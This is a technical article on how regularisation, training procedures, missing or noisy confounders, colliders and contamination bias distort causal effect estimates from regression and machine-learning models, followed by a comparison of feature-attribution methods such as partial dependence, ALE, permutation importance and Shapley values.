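Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which starts with small weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Most practitioners stop training when the error on held-out data no longer improves, and this early stopping is also a form of regularisation. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) lists it among the methods that researchers have linked to ridge, along with dropout and the feature subsampling in random forests.

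In a linear model that starts from (0, 0), the gap between each estimate and its true value closes exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. If we define time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the steps are small, then

sum at time t = 1 − e^(−1.9t)

difference at time t = 1 − e^(−0.1t).

The model therefore learns the sum 19 times faster than the difference. At ρ = 0.99, it would learn it 199 times faster.

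| Time | Smoking (true effect 1) | Diet (true effect 0) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | below 0.0001 |

By time 2, the model has removed 97% of the avoidable error, and diet's coefficient is near its highest. After that, training mostly moves effect back from diet to smoking, which barely lowers the loss. The validation loss starts at 1.09 and falls to 0.097 by time 10. Further training cannot bring it below the noise variance of 0.09, so somebody watching the loss curve would probably think that training had finished.

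Pichler and Hartig saw a similar path in neural networks with three hidden layers, which they trained on 1,000 cases of nearly the same example. They calculated the average conditional effects after every training step. Both estimates began near zero and rose together. Then one continued to about 1 while the other fell back to about 0, with little change in fit. This happened with 50 units per layer and with 500. The networks needed far more steps to separate the two features' effects than to predict reasonably well.

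They suggest that some *simplicity bias*, the reported tendency of neural networks to learn simpler patterns than the data contain, may come from the habit of stopping training once validation loss levels off, rather than from the networks themselves. The linear calculation makes this plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the reported bias arises this way.

When data are limited, the late steps of training fit noise as well as the true difference, because the direction that the model learns last is also the one that the data measure worst. A stopping point that suits prediction may still be the wrong one for estimating the effect of diet.

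### Boosting

*Boosting* builds a model in stages, fitting each new component to the errors left by the earlier ones. The simplest linear version picks the most useful feature at each stage and adds its fitted slope to the model. In the standard case, the first stage correctly gives smoking a coefficient of 1 and leaves nothing for diet to explain. The usual worry about boosting is that it greedily fits the stronger feature first, but that order causes no bias here.

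With true effects of (1, 0.1), the first stage gives smoking a coefficient of 1.09, the same as the lasso's refit, but boosting then fits the remaining errors. These are still slightly associated with diet, so the second stage gives diet a coefficient of 0.019. Smoking's coefficient is now too high given diet's, and the third stage lowers it to 1.073. Each further pair of stages reduces the remaining error in both coefficients by 19%, which is 1 − ρ². After 20 stages the estimates are about (1.01, 0.09), and they approach (1, 0.1) with more stages.

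Pichler and Hartig observed this reversal in a linear booster trained on two features with a correlation of 0.9. The stronger feature's coefficient began at about 1.5 because it had absorbed the weaker feature's effect. Later stages lowered it and raised the other coefficient in small steps until both were correct. This surprised Pichler and Hartig, who had expected the greediness to last. A booster that stops early would keep some of the first stage's error.

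Step size also matters. Most boosting software adds only a fraction of each fitted component. If that fraction is tiny, smoking's coefficient rises to 0.9 before diet's begins to move, and then both rise together to (1, 0.1). Smoking's coefficient never exceeds its true effect, but if training stops early, the model may give diet no effect. In this example, the estimates follow the same path as those of a lasso whose penalty gradually falls to zero.

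Boosted decision trees are harder to analyse. Pichler and Hartig found that trees by themselves could cause both errors: shallow trees were especially greedy, and complex trees attributed a small part of one feature's strong effect to a collinear feature that had no effect. They say they can only speculate about the mechanism. They also note that modern boosting software has borrowed techniques from random forests, such as hiding features, and suspect that the resulting spillover may even help by making predictions more stable.

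### Regularisation-induced confounding

Researchers often want the effect of just one feature, such as a drug or a policy. They call this feature the *treatment* and the others *controls*. When features are correlated, penalising only the controls' coefficients can make the bias in the treatment's estimated effect worse. This approach can seem sensible because there may be many controls and the treatment's coefficient is the one researchers want to get right.

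Suppose the ministry wants to estimate the effect of diet and treats smoking as a control. Ridge with a penalty of 0.1 on both coefficients gave diet a coefficient of 0.225. If the penalty applies only to smoking, diet's coefficient rises to 0.31 because it can absorb smoking's effect without being penalized. The ministry would then fund a useless campaign based on this estimate.

Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and Confounding in Linear Regression for Treatment Effect Estimation*, named this *regularisation-induced confounding*. The analyst has measured the confounder and put it in the model, but the penalty partly removes it again. DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, give a formula for the bias under a ridge penalty. (They note a minor error in the earlier version by Hahn and colleagues, which has the opposite sign.)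 For one standardised control, it reduces to

bias = ρ × λ / (1 − ρ² + λ) × effect of the control.

The middle term is the share of the control's coefficient that the penalty removes, here 0.1/0.29 or about a third. Multiplying by ρ gives the part that the treatment can absorb, so the bias is 0.9 × 0.345 × 1 = 0.31. The formula does not include the treatment's own effect, so the bias is the same for a useless treatment as for a powerful one, and a large estimate does not imply a small bias. If researchers assign the treatment at random, ρ and the bias are both close to zero, however heavily they penalise the controls.

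Analysts can't easily allow for this bias because, as the formula shows, it depends on the controls' true effects, which nobody knows. DiTraglia and Liu add that analysts usually reason about λ by considering how large those effects are likely to be, but not how strongly the controls are related to the treatment. A penalty that is reasonable for predicting the outcome can therefore be badly wrong for estimating the treatment's effect.

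Hahn and colleagues work in Bayesian statistics, where a *prior* distribution centred on zero acts as the penalty. One of their simulations had 1,000 cases and a treatment with a true effect of 0.1. Two of the 51 controls also had effects of 0.1, and one of those two had a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the model that shrank the controls' effects towards zero overestimated the treatment effect by 0.048 on average, nearly half its true size. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time. Least squares was almost unbiased, and its intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time. The shrinkage model's intervals were also less than half as long as those from least squares, so its results looked more precise.

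Stronger confounding produced more bias. In a simulation with 100 cases and 30 controls, the controls accounted for 90% of the variance of the treatment, whose true effect was about 0.71. The shrinkage model underestimated this effect by 0.45 on average, because here the confounding ran in the opposite direction.

Hahn and colleagues also reanalysed the data that Donohue and Levitt had used to argue that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States. With the original 66 controls, least squares gave an interval of −0.17 to −0.09 for the effect on violent crime. Shrinking the controls' coefficients, with the same data and model, gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.30, which would mean that abortion increased violent crime. Shrinkage alone reversed the conclusion, but the comparison cannot show which interval is right because nobody knows the true effect.

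Their remedy is to predict the treatment from the controls first, then estimate its effect from the part that the controls do not predict. In the example, that part is diet minus 0.9 times smoking. It is uncorrelated with smoking, so shrinking smoking's coefficient does not shift any of smoking's effect to diet, and the estimate for diet returns to zero. In the first simulation above, this reduced the bias to 0.002. Double machine learning builds on the same idea.

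DiTraglia and Liu relay a deeper explanation from the statistician Antonio Linero, who calls the problem *prior dogmatism*. Confounding depends on the coefficients linking each control to the treatment, multiplied by those linking it to the outcome. A standard prior treats the two sets of coefficients as independent, with positive and negative values equally likely. With many controls, the products then mostly cancel, so the prior amounts to a firm belief that there is hardly any confounding, even though confounding is the reason to include the controls.

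### How Bayesian forests deal with it

The same problem affects flexible models, for which no simple formula exists. *Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017) examines BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small trees under a prior that favours simple ones. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a heart drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients who are likely to do badly. The risk rises sharply when one blood-pressure reading exceeds another. A tree needs many splits to represent that diagonal boundary, but a single split on the drug separates the patients nearly as well, because most of those beyond the boundary take it. The prior favours the single split, so the model attributes to the drug part of the risk that patients had before taking it.

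In 200 simulated datasets of 250 patients, with a drug effect of 1, BART had an average bias of 0.27, and 65% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect. Adding a feature for the estimated *propensity score* (each patient's probability of receiving the drug given the other features) reduced the bias to 0.14 and raised coverage to 95%. One split on this score can replace many splits on blood pressure, so attributing blood pressure's effect to the drug no longer makes the model much simpler.

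That was an improvement, but half of the bias remained. The authors say they designed the example to be difficult for trees. Their full method, the Bayesian causal forest, uses one group of trees for the patients' underlying risk and another for the treatment effect, so that analysts can regularise the two separately. In a further simulation with 250 cases and a nonlinear outcome, its typical error for the average effect was 0.26, compared with 0.84 for ordinary BART.

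Later work has focused on data with more features than people, where strong regularisation is unavoidable. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas, 2026) addresses weak confounders, which strongly predict who gets the treatment but have little effect on the outcome. A method that selects the best predictors of the outcome tends to drop these confounders. The paper's forest keeps every feature available and shrinks the trees' predicted values with a "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks small values heavily and large ones hardly at all.

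The horseshoe forest was compared with two other causal forests on simulated data with 100 patients, 500 features and between one and 20 weak confounders. A causal forest with a prior that concentrates on a few features became much less accurate as the number of weak confounders grew, and its intervals missed the true value more often. The horseshoe forest stayed accurate, and its intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time. The original Bayesian causal forest was also stable, but its intervals were so wide that nearly all of them contained the true value. The sparse method failed in a similar way to the lasso, by dropping a weak feature and letting another feature absorb its effect. The comparison used only one simulation design, chosen by the horseshoe forest's inventors.

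The propensity score remains the standard protection against regularisation-induced confounding. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) calls this confounding a well-known challenge for BART and extends the remedy to studies of how a treatment works, where the intermediate step needs its own protection because it is not randomly assigned. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) develops a new way to shrink the estimated treatment effects, but still includes the propensity score as an input to the trees that model underlying risk.

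## Biased effects that more data does not cure

With unlimited data, an analyst could set the penalty to zero, switch off dropout and train to convergence, which would remove most of the bias that training causes. Other biases would remain, because even the best possible prediction contains them. More data bring a flexible model closer to the mean outcome at each combination of feature values, but the slopes of that mean may differ from the causal effects. A model can therefore have no excess error on an in-distribution test and still give the wrong effects.

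### A missing confounder

Suppose the outcome depends on the measured features x and on one variable z that nobody recorded:

y = x'β + γz + e.

If z is correlated with the features, they can partly predict it. Let d be the list of coefficients from a regression of z on the features, if somebody could run one. Least squares without z then returns, on average,

β + γd.

The second term is *omitted-variable bias*. For each feature, it equals the missing variable's effect multiplied by the average difference in that variable between people who are one unit apart on the feature but alike on the other features. Neither factor depends on the sample size. When nobody had recorded smoking, diet's coefficient of 0.9 was smoking's effect of 1 multiplied by 0.9, the average difference in smoking between people one unit apart on diet.

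scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the documentation of a popular Python library, simulates the hourly wages of 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2 to the wage, each year of experience adds 0.2, each unit of a parent's hourly wage adds 1, and each unit of ability adds 5. Abler people are more likely to get a degree. A linear regression on all four features recovers the true coefficients and has an R² of 0.975 on test cases. Without ability, R² is 0.968, but the coefficient of the degree is too high.

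The documentation shows the fitted coefficients only in a chart, but we can calculate the error from the bias formula and the published code. Ability has a standard deviation of 0.15, and graduates average about 0.195 higher than non-graduates with the same parental wage. Multiplying that difference by ability's coefficient of 5 gives a bias of nearly 1, so the degree appears to be worth about 3.0 instead of 2. With the 8,000 training cases, the standard error is only about 0.03, so an ordinary confidence interval would lie far above the true value, and a larger sample would only narrow it around 3.

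R² barely changes because parental wages account for about four fifths of the variation in wages. The unexplained share rises by more than a quarter, from 2.5% to 3.2%, but an analyst who never had data on ability would see only an R² of 0.968. Switching to a neural network wouldn't help either, because the mean wage given the three remaining features does differ by about 3 between graduates and non-graduates.

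Researchers sometimes dismiss a possible confounder because its association with the outcome is not statistically significant. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) quotes a study that ruled out most demographic, social and economic differences between patients for this reason. The formula does not support this, because the bias depends on the size of the missing variable's effect, and a small study can easily fail to detect an effect large enough to matter.

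### A confounder measured with noise

scikit-learn notes that in practice researchers either do not observe ability or estimate it from proxies such as IQ tests, which also partly measure education. Even a proxy whose only fault is random noise can leave a large bias.

In the smoking and diet example, suppose that people misreport how much they smoke. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. If true smoking has variance 1 and the reports add independent noise of variance v = 0.25, the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8. As before, smoking has an effect of 1, diet has none, and their correlation is 0.9. The best linear predictor has coefficients

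reported smoking: (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v) = 0.19 / 0.44 = 0.43

diet: ρv / (1 − ρ² + v) = 0.225 / 0.44 = 0.51.

The feature with no effect gets the larger coefficient. This spillover occurs without any regularisation. The coefficients are still right for prediction, because among people who report the same amount of smoking, those with worse diets actually smoke more on average, so diet corrects some of the error in the reports.

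These formulas are the same as those for a ridge penalty of λ = v on smoking's coefficient alone, which leads to regularisation-induced confounding. An analyst with more data can reduce the penalty, but collecting more reports of smoking does not make them more accurate.

The bias depends heavily on the correlation. At ρ = 0.5, the same noise would give coefficients of 0.75 and 0.125, and at ρ = 0 it would give 0.8 and 0. The bias also depends on which feature has the noise. If diet had a reliability of 0.8 as well, the coefficients would be 0.59 and 0.30, and smoking would again have the larger one. So when two features are highly correlated, the one that looks more important may be the one that researchers measured better.

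This bias easily produces "significant" results. In the example with 100 people and a noise variance of 0.09 in the outcome, diet's coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.075, so diet would pass a significance test almost every time. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, calculated how often such false findings occur under conditions more typical of social science. A test at the usual threshold should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. Their rates for a feature that has no effect once the confounder is held fixed are as follows, with the confounder equally correlated with the feature and the outcome:

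| Sample size | Each correlation | False findings at reliability 0.4 | False findings at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

False-positive rates are highest in the largest samples, even though the correlations there are the weakest. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks but the bias does not, so the test is increasingly likely to give a significant result for an effect that does not exist. A reliability of 0.8 is conventionally acceptable for a psychological scale with several questions, and Westfall and Yarkoni consider 0.4 fairly typical of a single question.

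They illustrate the problem with a simulated summer in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 days, sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49. Holding the recorded temperature fixed reduces the correlation to −0.02, but holding fixed people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" the heat ratings in 92% of the runs.

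Their remedy is *structural equation modelling*, which treats each recorded feature as a true value plus noise and estimates the effects of the true values. Researchers can estimate the noise from how well the answers to several questions about the same trait agree. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this with data from 604 people who had filled in two competing personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and personality theorists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. In ordinary regressions, both versions nevertheless seemed to predict many behaviours independently, but in the structural models they almost never did. Some of that difference may come from lower statistical power, since correcting for noise makes estimates less precise,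 but the structural models still detected separate contributions from traits that the theorists consider distinct.

When each feature is measured with a single question, the analyst has to assume a reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values, and the smoking example shows why that is necessary. Subtracting the correct noise variance of 0.25 from the variance of reported smoking before solving for the coefficients gives exactly (1, 0). Assuming a reliability of 0.9 instead of 0.8 gives (0.60, 0.36), and assuming 0.7 gives (2.9, −1.7). Below about 0.65 there is no sensible answer, because the implied correlation between true smoking and diet would exceed 1. When features are this highly correlated, the correction is useful only if the analyst knows the reliability quite precisely.

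### Colliders and mediators

So far the bias has come from a variable that the model lacks or has only in a noisy form. Adding a feature can also introduce bias, so including everything available is not a reliable fix. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses what econometricians call "bad control", where adding a variable to a regression moves a coefficient away from the effect it is meant to represent.

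A collider is the clearest case. Let

y = x + e

c = x + y + e',

where x and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The effect of x on y is 1, and a regression of y on x alone finds it, with an expected squared error of 1. Now add c. Subtracting x from c leaves y + e', a noisy reading of the outcome itself. The model then has two equally good guesses at y, namely x and c − x, each off by noise of variance 1. The best prediction is their average:

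(x + (c − x)) / 2 = c/2.

Adding c reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5 and the coefficient of x from 1 to 0. Anyone who chose features by test error would include c and conclude that x has no effect.

The coefficient on x could take almost any value without affecting the model's accuracy. If x contributes k units to c instead of one, so that c = kx + y + e', the best prediction becomes ((1 − k)x + c)/2. Each unit of x then appears to lower the outcome by half a unit when k = 2 and to raise it by half a unit when k = 0. The expected squared error is always 0.5, because subtracting kx from c leaves y + e' whatever the value of k.

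A mediator also changes the coefficient of x, but the new coefficient can be a correct answer to another question. The *total effect* of x is everything that changing x does to the outcome, and the *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through the mediator. Suppose now that c comes before y:

c = 2x + u

y = c/2 + v,

with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 2 in u and 0.5 in v. Raising x by one unit raises c by 2 and therefore y by 1, so the total effect is 1, as before. A regression on x and c again gives coefficients of 0 and 0.5. This time the 0 is right as an estimate of the direct effect, because x affects y only through c.

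The two pairs of equations generate the same joint distribution of x, c and y, so no amount of data from that distribution can show which pair produced it. The fitted coefficient of 0 is the correct direct effect if c is a mediator, but it is wrong if c is a collider. To decide which applies, the analyst needs knowledge from outside the data, such as whether c happened before or after y.

Even with a genuine mediator, the direct effect is harder to estimate than the total effect. *Good & Bad Controls*, a teaching notebook, describes a mediator that shares an unobserved cause with the outcome. The mediator is then also a collider, because both the feature and the hidden cause affect it. For example, let h be the hidden cause, and let

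m = x + h + u

y = m + h + e,

where x, h and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. A regression of y on x alone gives the correct total effect of 1. If the analyst adds m to isolate the direct effect, which is zero, the coefficient of x becomes −0.5. Among people with the same m, those with a higher x tend to have a lower h, and the model attributes the missing h to x. An analyst could therefore randomise x perfectly and still get its direct effect wrong.

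### Several treatments in one regression

Economists often estimate the effects of several treatments in one regression. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, show that each estimate can then include part of the other treatments' effects, even if no confounder is missing and every measurement is exact. They call this *contamination bias*.

Their example has two schools of equal size that assign pupils at random to a regular class, a small class or a regular class with a teaching aide. The chances differ between schools:

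| | Regular class | Small class | Teaching aide | Effect of small class | Effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| School B | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 1 |

The researcher regresses test scores on indicators for small class, aide and school. Small classes have no effect on any pupil, but their coefficient is −0.47 no matter how many pupils take part.

The error arises because the regression fits a single aide effect for both schools. Its estimate is 0.29, far below the true effect of 1 in school B, so it overestimates school B's baseline to fit the high scores of pupils with aides there. If pupils in regular classes score 0 in both schools, the estimated baseline for school B is 0.53. Nine tenths of all pupils in small classes are in school B, where they actually score 0, so the regression gives small classes a large negative coefficient to bring their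 predicted scores back down.

This could not happen with only one treatment. The economist Joshua Angrist showed in 1998 that a regression on one randomised treatment and the school indicators gives a weighted average of the treatment's effects in each school, with no negative weights. With several treatments, each coefficient also includes the effects of the other treatments, with weights that average to zero across pupils. The bias therefore disappears if each of the other treatments has the same effect in every school. It also disappears if the schools assign small classes and aides independently, so that a pupil can have both.

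Contamination bias shows up in prediction error, unlike bias from a missing confounder, a noisy feature or a collider. A model that let the aide's effect differ between schools would predict better and estimate the effects correctly. The improvement in prediction would be small, though. If other sources of variation in pupils' scores have a variance of 1, the expected squared error would fall only from 1.04 to 1.

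Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues then looked for the bias in nine published studies. One was Project STAR, the 1980s Tennessee experiment on which they modelled the example. It randomised pupils in 79 schools, and the reanalysis covered nearly 6,000 kindergartners. The ordinary regression estimates were 5.3 percentile points for a small class and 0.2 for an aide. The contamination bias was 0.16 for small classes and −0.18 for aides, neither distinguishable from zero.

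The bias was small even though the effects varied a lot between schools, with standard deviations of about 11 points for small classes and 9 for aides. Assignment rates were similar enough across schools to keep the contamination weights small, and the weights were only weakly related to the treatment effects. If that relationship had been as unfavorable as possible, the bias could have reached about 1.7 points for small classes and 1.5 for aides.

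The other five experiments showed no evidence of bias either. The remaining three studies were observational comparisons of racial groups, which the reanalysis treats as descriptions, not causal estimates. Two of these had statistically significant and sizeable contamination. In those two, the probability of belonging to a given group varied most with the control variables (a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.14 or less in the five other experiments). The theory predicts this pattern, but nine studies are too few to say how common the problem is.

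The paper offers three remedies, all implemented in an accompanying software package. The first lets every treatment's effect vary with the control variables and then averages over the whole population. This works well if people of every kind had a reasonable chance of each treatment, but six of the nine studies did not fully meet that condition. The second compares one treatment at a time with the control group and leaves everybody else out. In the two-school example, it correctly estimates the effect of small classes as zero. However, each treatment's estimate then averages over a different mix of people, so it is hard to tell which treatment works better. The third reweights people so that all the estimates average over the same mix, giving little weight to kinds of people who rarely received one of the treatments.

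### A case for stronger shrinkage

Shrinkage biases effect estimates when the features include every confounder, but it can sometimes reduce bias when a confounder is missing. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) argues that analysts who want causal coefficients should often shrink them more than prediction requires, even with unlimited data.

The argument rests on a similarity between confounding and overfitting. In a finite sample, the noise in the outcome is slightly correlated with the features by chance, which moves the least-squares coefficients away from the true ones. A hidden common cause also makes the unexplained part of the outcome correlated with the features, and the formula for the resulting error is the same. Ridge and lasso reduce the error from chance correlations, so they should also reduce the error from hidden causes if it looks similar.

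The similarity depends on strong assumptions. Janzing's model is linear, and its hidden causes influence the outcome in a random direction, unrelated to the true effects or to how those causes influence the features. The true effects have no preferred direction and come from a distribution centred on zero. Under these conditions, the error from confounding tends to be largest in the directions where the features vary least, which are also where ridge shrinks the coefficients most. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the difference between the coefficients would be √19, or about 4.4, times the typical error in their sum.

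Suppose the best predictor has coefficients of 1 for smoking and 0 for diet. If these are the true effects, adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 introduces error by changing them to 0.725 and 0.225. But if the true effects are 0.5 each and a hidden cause has biased the coefficients, the same penalty removes about half the error. The data are identical in both cases, so an analyst must rely on an assumption about the confounding to decide whether to add the penalty.

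Cross-validation cannot choose the right penalty, because it selects the one that predicts best in the same confounded population. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the coefficients. If the coefficient vector lies mostly in directions in which the features hardly vary, the estimate is high and the method shrinks the coefficients more.

In 69% of simulation runs with 1,000 cases, 30 features and confounding that followed the model, this method with a ridge penalty clearly improved on both unpenalised regression and guessing zero for every effect. Ridge with a cross-validated penalty did so in 8%. The simulations matched the method's assumptions closely, so they show that it can work when those assumptions hold but don't measure how often the assumptions hold.

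Janzing also tested the method on two real datasets. One came from a device in which a light sensor faced a laptop screen showing a nine-pixel image from a camera. Two randomly controlled lamps affected both the camera and the sensor. When the analysis left out the lamps' settings, the method significantly improved the coefficients in three of 12 cases and never made them worse than cross-validation did.

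The other dataset related the taste of red wine to 11 of its ingredients. Janzing took the regression on all 11 as the truth, then left out alcohol to create confounding. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. Guessing that no ingredient has any effect scores 0.5 on the same scale, so most of the gain came from shrinking badly wrong coefficients. Ridge in particular recovered little about which ingredients matter.

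Many familiar confounders do not fit the assumptions behind Janzing's result. If poverty makes people smoke more and eat worse, and also increases their cancer risk in some other way, it raises the coefficients for smoking and poor diet together. The error is then in the sum of the coefficients, which ridge regression hardly shrinks. Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its assumptions, and says that stronger shrinkage does not solve any of the hard problems of causal inference.

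## Simulations in which the true effects are known

With real data, nobody can check an estimated effect against the truth. In a simulation, researchers write the equation that generates the outcome, so they know every effect in advance and can measure how far a trained model's estimates are from the true values. But a random forest or a neural network has no coefficient for smoking or diet, so researchers first need a method for estimating effects from the model. Some popular methods are unreliable when features are correlated, even if the model is good.

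### Slopes and effect curves

The average conditional effect (ACE), which Pichler and Hartig use, comes closest to a coefficient. For each slope that goes into the average, the analyst raises one person's smoking by a small step h, changes nothing else, and divides the change in the prediction by h:

ACE = average of [f(smoking + h, diet) − f(smoking, diet)] / h,

where f is the fitted model. A forest's predictions form a staircase whose exact slope is zero almost everywhere, so h has to be large enough to carry some people over a step.

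If a feature's effect varies with its value, the estimated average effect depends on how the analyst weights the cases. Pichler and Hartig simulated a feature with an effect of 2 at values below 2 and no effect above that. The unweighted ACE of a neural network was 1.95. When they gave more weight to regions with few cases, it was 1.48, the same as the slope of a linear regression. They generally recommend the weighted version, but the unweighted one better estimates what would happen if the feature changed slightly for everyone in the data.

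The ACE moves each person only a little, so the model stays close to the data it learned from. *Partial dependence* (PD), which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, moves people much further. The analyst sets everyone's smoking to the same value s, leaves their diets alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(s) = average of f(s, diet) over all the diets in the data.

Repeating this for many values of s gives a curve.

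Suppose s is two standard deviations above average and smoking and poor diet have a correlation of 0.9. People who smoke that much have an average diet score of about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. PD uses everybody's diet instead, and about 83% of those scores are more than two of these smaller standard deviations from 1.8. Most of the predictions it averages are therefore for heavy smokers with ordinary or good diets, who barely appear in the data. A linear model extends its straight line to them, so the slope of its PD curve equals its smoking coefficient. A flexible model could predict almost anything for them without much effect on its test error.

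Averaging the predictions only over people who really smoke about that much would fix this, but it has the same problem as a regression that omits a variable. Apley (2016) calls the result a marginal plot and rejects it for this reason in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Suppose a perfect model uses only smoking, with a slope of 1. People with worse diets smoke more, so the marginal plot for diet rises by 0.9 for each standard deviation of diet, even though the model ignores diet.

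Apley proposes *accumulated local effects* (ALE) instead. The analyst divides smoking into narrow intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst calculates the prediction at its upper end minus the prediction at its lower end, using that person's own diet. These differences are averaged within each interval and then added up from the lowest interval to the highest. In symbols,

ALE(s) = ∫ (average slope of f among people whose smoking is z) dz, for z up to s,

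minus a constant that centres the curve on zero. Taking differences removes diet's own contribution, and using only people in the interval avoids combinations that don't exist. For a smooth model, the ACE is the average slope of the ALE curve, with each part of the curve weighted by the number of people there.

ALE avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can't correct a wrong model. If the true effects are 1 for smoking and 0 for diet but the fitted coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, then the ACE, the PD curve and the ALE curve all have slopes of 0.7 and 0.3.

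### Permutation importance

Many analysts only want to know which features matter most. Breiman proposed in 2001 to shuffle one feature's values among the cases and measure how much the model's error rises. This *permutation importance* has no sign and is measured in units of prediction error. For a linear model fitted by least squares to standardised features, it is about twice the squared coefficient, so halving the coefficient cuts the importance to a quarter.

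Shuffling creates the same unrealistic combinations as partial dependence. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. After the analyst shuffles pregnancy, the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features. Five features had an effect of 1, one had no effect, and the other four had effects of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression all ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the features with an effect of 1 a correlation of 0.9. The forest and the network ranked this pair above the three other features with the same effect, and often above the feature with an effect of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

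In a variant, they reduced the pair's effects to 0.8. At high correlations, the flexible models still ranked the pair too high. This error shrank with more data but was still present at 5,000 cases.

A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended on only one feature, and a random forest was trained on 200 cases in which a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended roughly on the first feature alone. Where there were none, because one feature was high and the other low, the predictions depended on both features, since each tree's prediction came from cases in which both were high or both were low. Shuffling the second feature moves many cases into these regions without data, so the prediction error rises and the feature looks important.

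A forest can therefore make diet look more important than it is, either because of spillover, which affects predictions for real people, or because of unreliable predictions for combinations of features that almost no one has. Permutation importance combines both errors, whereas the ACE mostly avoids the second, which is an important reason Pichler and Hartig chose it.

Researchers have tried to fix permutation importance by restricting the shuffling to realistic values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops three such methods and finds that they identify the important features far better than unrestricted shuffling does. But the restriction also changes what the analyst measures. If smoking is replaced only with values plausible for a person's diet, its importance in a correct linear model falls from 2 to 2 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.38, although its effect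 is still 1. The lower figure measures how much smoking adds to a prediction once diet is known.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In machine learning, analysts use them to give each feature a share of the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction. To calculate these shares, they reveal the person's features one at a time, record how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and average each feature's changes over every possible order. SHAP, the popular software that Laberge and colleagues used to compare neural networks, calculates Shapley values.

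Shapley methods differ in how they fill in features that the analyst has not yet revealed. *Interventional* Shapley values draw them from random people, while *conditional* Shapley values draw them from people who share the features already revealed. The two agree when features are independent.

Suppose a person is one standard deviation above average in both smoking and poor diet, and a correct model has coefficients of 1 for smoking and 0 for diet. The average prediction is 0, and the prediction for this person is 1. If the analyst reveals diet first and fills in smoking with values from random people, the expected prediction stays at 0, and revealing smoking then raises it by 1. Smoking also contributes 1 when it is revealed first, so the interventional values are 1 for smoking and 0 for diet.

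With conditional values, revealing diet first raises the expected prediction to 0.9, because people with this diet smoke more than average. Smoking then adds only 0.1. If smoking is revealed first, it adds 1 and diet adds nothing. The averages are 0.55 for smoking and 0.45 for diet, so diet gets nearly half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the same problem in a linear model with two correlated features.

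| Coefficients of the model (smoking, diet) | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model: 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Model with spillover: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.52, 0.48 |

Conditional values are nearly the same for the correct model and the one with spillover, but interventional values differ. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that in a linear model, each interventional value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. Any error in the coefficient therefore carries over to the interventional value.

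Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are better in general. They compared the two in credit scoring and biological discovery, and a different type worked better in each. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends interventional values for debugging because they can show whether a model relies on weight or body mass index, while conditional values split the credit among correlated features.

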